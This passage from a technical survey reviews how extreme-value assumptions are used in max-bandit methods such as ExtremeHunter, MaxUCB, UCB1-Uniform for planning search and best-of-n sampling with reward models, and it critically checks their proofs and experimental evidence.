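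More samples don't correct the error caused by a threshold that is too low. Under a generalised Pareto law, the ratio (1 − F)/f of the tail function to the density is linear with slope γ. For the normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel class (γ = 0), the slope is −0.20 at the level that 5% of samples exceed and −0.08 at the level that 0.1% exceed. A negative slope corresponds to a bounded tail, so normal rewards can look bounded at any threshold with enough data above it for a precise fit.

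### Scheduling heuristics and network traffic

In 2005, Cicirello and Smith fitted extreme-value distributions to the results of randomized scheduling heuristics. Streeter and Smith objected in 2006 that such distributions often fit poorly, and designed ThresholdAscent to work without them.

The limit theorem gives only weak support for the original assumption. It describes the best of many independent results, but a pull may be a single run of a heuristic, and the result of one run can have almost any distribution. A schedule also can't be better than the optimal one, so its quality has an upper limit, while the Gumbel and Fréchet distributions have none. Either distribution might still fit well over the observed range, but the learner needs it to hold beyond that range.

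Network traffic is a more plausible source of power-law rewards. Carpentier and Valko tested ExtremeHunter on data from five laptops on a company network. Each laptop was an arm, and each reward was the number of packet flows it started in four seconds. ExtremeHunter had lower extreme regret than both ThresholdAscent and an ordinary UCB rule. Carpentier and Valko chose laptops with long enough recordings and relied on earlier research for the claim that traffic is heavy-tailed. They report no estimates of α or of the second-order exponent ρ, so the test does not establish that ExtremeHunter's assumptions hold for these data.

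A laptop can start only so many connections in four seconds, so a power law can describe the counts only up to some level. Traffic also comes in bursts, so several consecutive high counts may reflect a single event. A recording with 50 excesses may therefore contain much less information for estimating the tail than 50 independent excesses would.

### Hyperparameter tuning

Nishihara and colleagues proved, with hyperparameter tuning in mind, that no policy can match the best arm for every set of distributions. In tuning, each pull trains a machine-learning model with randomly chosen settings and returns its error on validation data, which lies between 0 and 1. The only general guarantee concerns quantiles. Whatever the distribution, the best of 59 random settings has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of being in the top 5%.

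This guarantee does not specify how good the top 5% are. Nishihara and colleagues point out that this depends on how the user draws the settings. For example, suppose the best learning rate is 0.001 and the user searches between 0.00001 and 1. Drawing the logarithm uniformly produces values near 0.001 about 87 times as often as drawing the rate itself uniformly. With the same model and data, the choice changes the constant A in the tail A ε^β by the same factor but leaves the exponent β unchanged.

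Nishihara and colleagues doubted that assumptions from extreme-value theory suit this problem and left open which assumptions would be realistic. Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied that question using data from four benchmarks. Each arm was a class of models, such as neural networks or boosted decision trees. For each arm, they recorded 200 or 250 pulls per dataset and repeated this about 30 times.

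The rewards were bounded and left-skewed, with many good results close to the maximum and a long tail of poor ones. This is almost the opposite of a Pareto distribution, where most rewards are near the minimum and a few are enormous. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also found similar shapes in a search over neural-network architectures, although the arms differed less there.

The constant L from their regret analysis has a counterpart U that bounds the tail from above,

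Lε ≤ P(X > x* − ε) ≤ Uε,

where x* is the arm's upper limit. In most cases, they found L above 1 and U below 10, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A large L means that rewards close to the limit are common.

For a tail of the form A ε^β, assuming that L is positive and U is finite all the way down to ε = 0 is the same as assuming β = 1. If β is above 1, the ratio of the tail to ε tends to zero as ε does, so L = 0, and if β is below 1, the ratio is unbounded, so U is infinite. But the estimates of L and U leave out the top 1% of rewards, which is the part that determines β. A tail that equals 2ε down to ε = 0.005 and 400ε² below that would give L = U = 2 in the measured range, although β is 2 and the true L is 0. One of the paper's own illustrations has the same problem, reporting L = 0.1 for the tail ε² because it considers only ε between 0.1 and 0.9.

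We might expect larger values of β, because a smooth function of d parameters typically has β = d/2 and some of the models have more than ten settings. However, performance often depends on only a few of those settings. With a horizon of 200, the top 1% of rewards matters less than in the limit, because 200 pulls of an arm produce only about two such rewards. The evidence therefore supports L and U as descriptions of short searches, but it does not establish how the tail behaves at the limit.

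### MaxUCB

Rezaei Balef and colleagues designed MaxUCB for rewards of this kind. The bonus that it adds to an arm's largest reward in round t is

(c ln t / T_i)²,

where T_i is the number of pulls of arm i so far and c controls exploration. The bonus shrinks as 1/T_i², much faster than the 1/√T_i of UCB1.

The proof uses the square to bound the probabilities that the best arm looks too bad and that an inferior arm looks too good. Let B be the best arm's bonus and Δ the difference between the two arms' expected maximums. The best arm looks too bad only if all T of its rewards lie at least B + Δ below its limit, which has probability at most exp(−TL(B + Δ)). Since B + Δ is at least 2√(BΔ) and √B = c ln t / T, T cancels and the bound becomes t^(-2Lc√Δ). The inferior arm looks too good only if one of its T_i rewards lies within its own bonus of its limit, which has probability at most U c² (ln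 t)²/T_i. This bound falls as the learner pulls the arm more often.

Adding up these probabilities gives a bound on the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm,

n^(1-s)/(1 − s) + 2c √(Un) ln n, with s = 2Lc√Δ.

With the right c, this gives the bound of order √n ln n mentioned earlier. The printed proof treats the numbers of pulls as fixed, although they depend on the rewards. Allowing for this requires a larger c but doesn't change the order in n if the arms have different upper limits.

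At the horizons in the experiments, the bound is too weak to be useful. For L = U = 1, Δ = 0.01 and the recommended c = 0.5, it allows about 206 pulls of an inferior arm when there are only 200 pulls in total. Inferior arms were actually pulled much less often, so the support for MaxUCB comes from its experimental results rather than from the bound.

The next table compares it with a single optimizer that searches all model classes and their settings together. A win means better average performance after 200 pulls.

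| Benchmark | Arms | Datasets | Tuning method | Wins for MaxUCB | Wins for ordinary UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | 7 | 200 | random search | 186 | 135 |
| TabRepoRaw | 7 | 30 | SMAC | 24 | 9 |
| YaHPOGym | 6 | 103 | SMAC | 64 | 62 |

SMAC, a Bayesian optimizer, uses earlier results to choose the next setting, so rewards tend to improve during the search and are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. On YaHPOGym, the best arm sometimes changed during the search. Rising Bandits, an algorithm designed for increasing rewards, won on 68 of the YaHPOGym datasets, more than MaxUCB did. On the datasets with the largest changes, MaxUCB's final results improved when the learner first pulled each arm several times and ignored those rewards.

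MaxUCB's results also depend on the choice of c. With c = 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would have won on only 10 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets. Rezaei Balef and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying a range of values on the same benchmarks but ran the competing algorithms with their default settings, so the comparison somewhat favors MaxUCB.

### Heuristic values in planning

In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Heuristic functions estimate the remaining cost from each state. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and uses a bandit rule at each branching point to choose which action to explore next. Each action is an arm, and its samples are the estimated costs of the states found below it, where lower is better.

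UCB1 suits this problem badly because it requires a known range, and estimated costs have no known range. Earlier work by Wissow and Asai assumed normal rewards instead, although costs can't be negative. Their 2026 paper uses the generalised Pareto distribution. Negating the costs, so that larger is better, gives values with an unknown upper limit, which a fit with negative γ would estimate as θ − σ/γ. Considering only values above a threshold also justifies ignoring dead ends, whose infinite cost would otherwise make an average infinite.

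Since γ and σ are hard to estimate, Asai and Wissow fix γ at −1, which makes the distribution uniform between two unknown limits. Their rule, UCB1-Uniform, picks the action with the lowest value of

(l + u)/2 − (u − l) √(6 t ln T),

where l and u are the lowest and highest estimated costs found below the action, t is the number of samples for it and T is the number for all actions together.

The exploration term grows with t, whereas in UCB1 it shrinks. Suppose the costs below two actions both range from 4 to 6, with four samples for one action and two for the other. Their values are −8.1 and −4.3, and the rule picks the lower value, so it continues with the action that has more samples. Asai and Wissow regard this as an advantage on plateaus, large regions where the estimated cost hardly changes, because the search concentrates on one plateau until it finds a way out.

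The theoretical guarantee is weak because its worst-case bound on mean regret grows as the cube of the number of pulls, while any rule's regret grows at most linearly with that number.

*Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search (Extended Abstract)* (Asai and Wissow, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also includes a rule with an adjustable exponent, UCB1-Power. It assumes that a cost falls below x with probability (x/u)^a, so a plays the role of β, but the lower limit is fixed at zero. Estimating the exponent made little difference on 772 planning problems, where the two rules solved 55 and 56.8 more than greedy best-first search, a standard method that always expands the state with the lowest estimated cost.

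The 2026 paper uses the same number of problems and again allows 10,000 evaluations per problem. The table shows the average number solved with two heuristics, FF and h_max.

| Method | Assumption about rewards | Solved with FF | Solved with h_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1-Uniform | uniform, unknown range | 606 | 456 |
| CHK-Uniform | uniform, unknown range | 375 | 225 |
| UCB1-Normal2 | normal | 583 | 317 |
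| UCB1-Normal2, maximum passed up the tree | normal | 578 | 442 |
| UCB1 | known range | 412 | 228 |
| ThresholdAscent | none | 162 | 170 |
| Greedy best-first search | not a bandit rule | 538 | 224 |

UCB1-Uniform solved the most problems with both heuristics, but its assumption about the tail can't be the main reason. CHK-Uniform makes the same assumption and has asymptotically optimal regret for uniform rewards, yet it solved far fewer problems. With h_max, a rule for normal rewards came close to UCB1-Uniform when the search passed an estimate of the maximum, rather than an average, up the tree. The growing exploration term and the way the search combines values seem to matter more than the shape of the reward distribution.

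Asai and Wissow don't test whether the estimated costs fit a uniform or generalised Pareto law. They argue that a search visits only a tiny, promising part of the state space, so the states it evaluates are already the extreme ones. They found that only 3.3% of evaluated states had a higher estimated cost than the initial state. However, the search chooses these states based on earlier results, whereas the theorem concerns independent samples above a threshold.

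The advantage was also smaller under competition conditions, with five minutes per problem. UCB1-Uniform solved 80.0 problems on average, compared with 81.6 for UCB1-Normal2. UCB1-Uniform scored higher for speed, 53.2 against 48.6, but that lead came from two of the ten problem domains.

### Scores of language-model answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a question, a separate reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. With only one source to sample from, the user has to decide only how many answers to generate. Best-of-n sampling raises a different question about tails, because a high score is useful only if the answer is correct.

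Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-N sampling by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers. If a fraction p of answers is correct, n answers contain about np correct and n(1 − p) wrong ones. The method succeeds when the highest-scoring answer is correct. As n grows, the success rate tends to 1 if the upper tail of the correct scores dominates and to 0 if that of the wrong scores does. If the tails are equally heavy, the success rate can approach a value in between. For instance, if correct and wrong answers have the same score distribution, the success rate is p for every n.

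Yano and colleagues derive the rate of improvement for each limit law. The subscripts c and w in the table stand for correct and wrong answers.

| Limit law | Success rate tends to 1 if | Failure rate, up to slower factors |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, normal scores | σ_c > σ_w | n^(-(σ_c²/σ_w² − 1)) |
| Fréchet | α_c < α_w | n^(-(α_w/α_c − 1)) |
| Weibull, same upper limit | β_c < β_w | n^(-(β_w/β_c − 1)) |

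All three rates follow from a short calculation. The highest correct score lies near the level that a correct answer exceeds with probability 1/(np). If a wrong answer exceeds this level with probability of order n^(-s), then at least one wrong answer does so with probability of order n^(1-s). For power-law tails, s is α_w/α_c, so the failure rate is the same as when a learner compares the raw maxima of two arms.

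For normal scores, the paper's main text gives a different exponent, 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1), from the Gumbel approximation. An appendix derives the table's exponent without that approximation. If σ_c is twice σ_w, the main text's exponent is 2 and the table's is 3. The Gumbel approximation is inaccurate here because failure requires a wrong answer to score far above the typical maximum for wrong answers, where the normal tail is much thinner than the approximation implies.

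All these rates are slow compared with the rate for perfect selection, which fails only if all n answers are wrong, with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose half the answers are correct and both groups have normally distributed scores with the same variance, but the mean for correct answers is one standard deviation higher. Best-of-n sampling then fails about 6% of the time with 100 answers and still about 1.6% with 10,000.

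More answers can also make the result worse. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger variance, success first rises with n and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two maxima draw level at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviations. n* is about 20 when calculated from one reward model's average scores for answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For another reward model and a harder set of problems, n* is above 10^30, so the decline would never occur in practice.

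To see which case is typical, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They report averages for 18 pairings of a reward model with a set of answers. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Yano and colleagues take the larger variance as a sign that wrong answers may often dominate the upper tail. But it is only weak evidence about the highest scores, because variance also reflects very low scores and many of the distributions have a longer lower tail.

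Their fitted distributions do not show which type of tail the scores have either. For one reward model, they tested how well several distributions fit the scores of correct answers to each problem. A skewed normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel class, passed the test for 74% of problems, and a skewed Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail, passed for 81%. Both fits use all the scores, most of which carry little information about the upper tail.

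Yano and colleagues nevertheless derive a useful stopping rule from the normal model. The user fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the component with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops sampling once n reaches the estimated n*. For one reward model, on problems where more sampling hurt, ordinary best-of-n accuracy fell from 19.0% with 32 answers to 5.7% with 8,192, while early stopping kept accuracy at 11.6%. Across all problems, the rule raised accuracy at the largest budget from 34.3% to 35.0% and reduced sampling by 32%.
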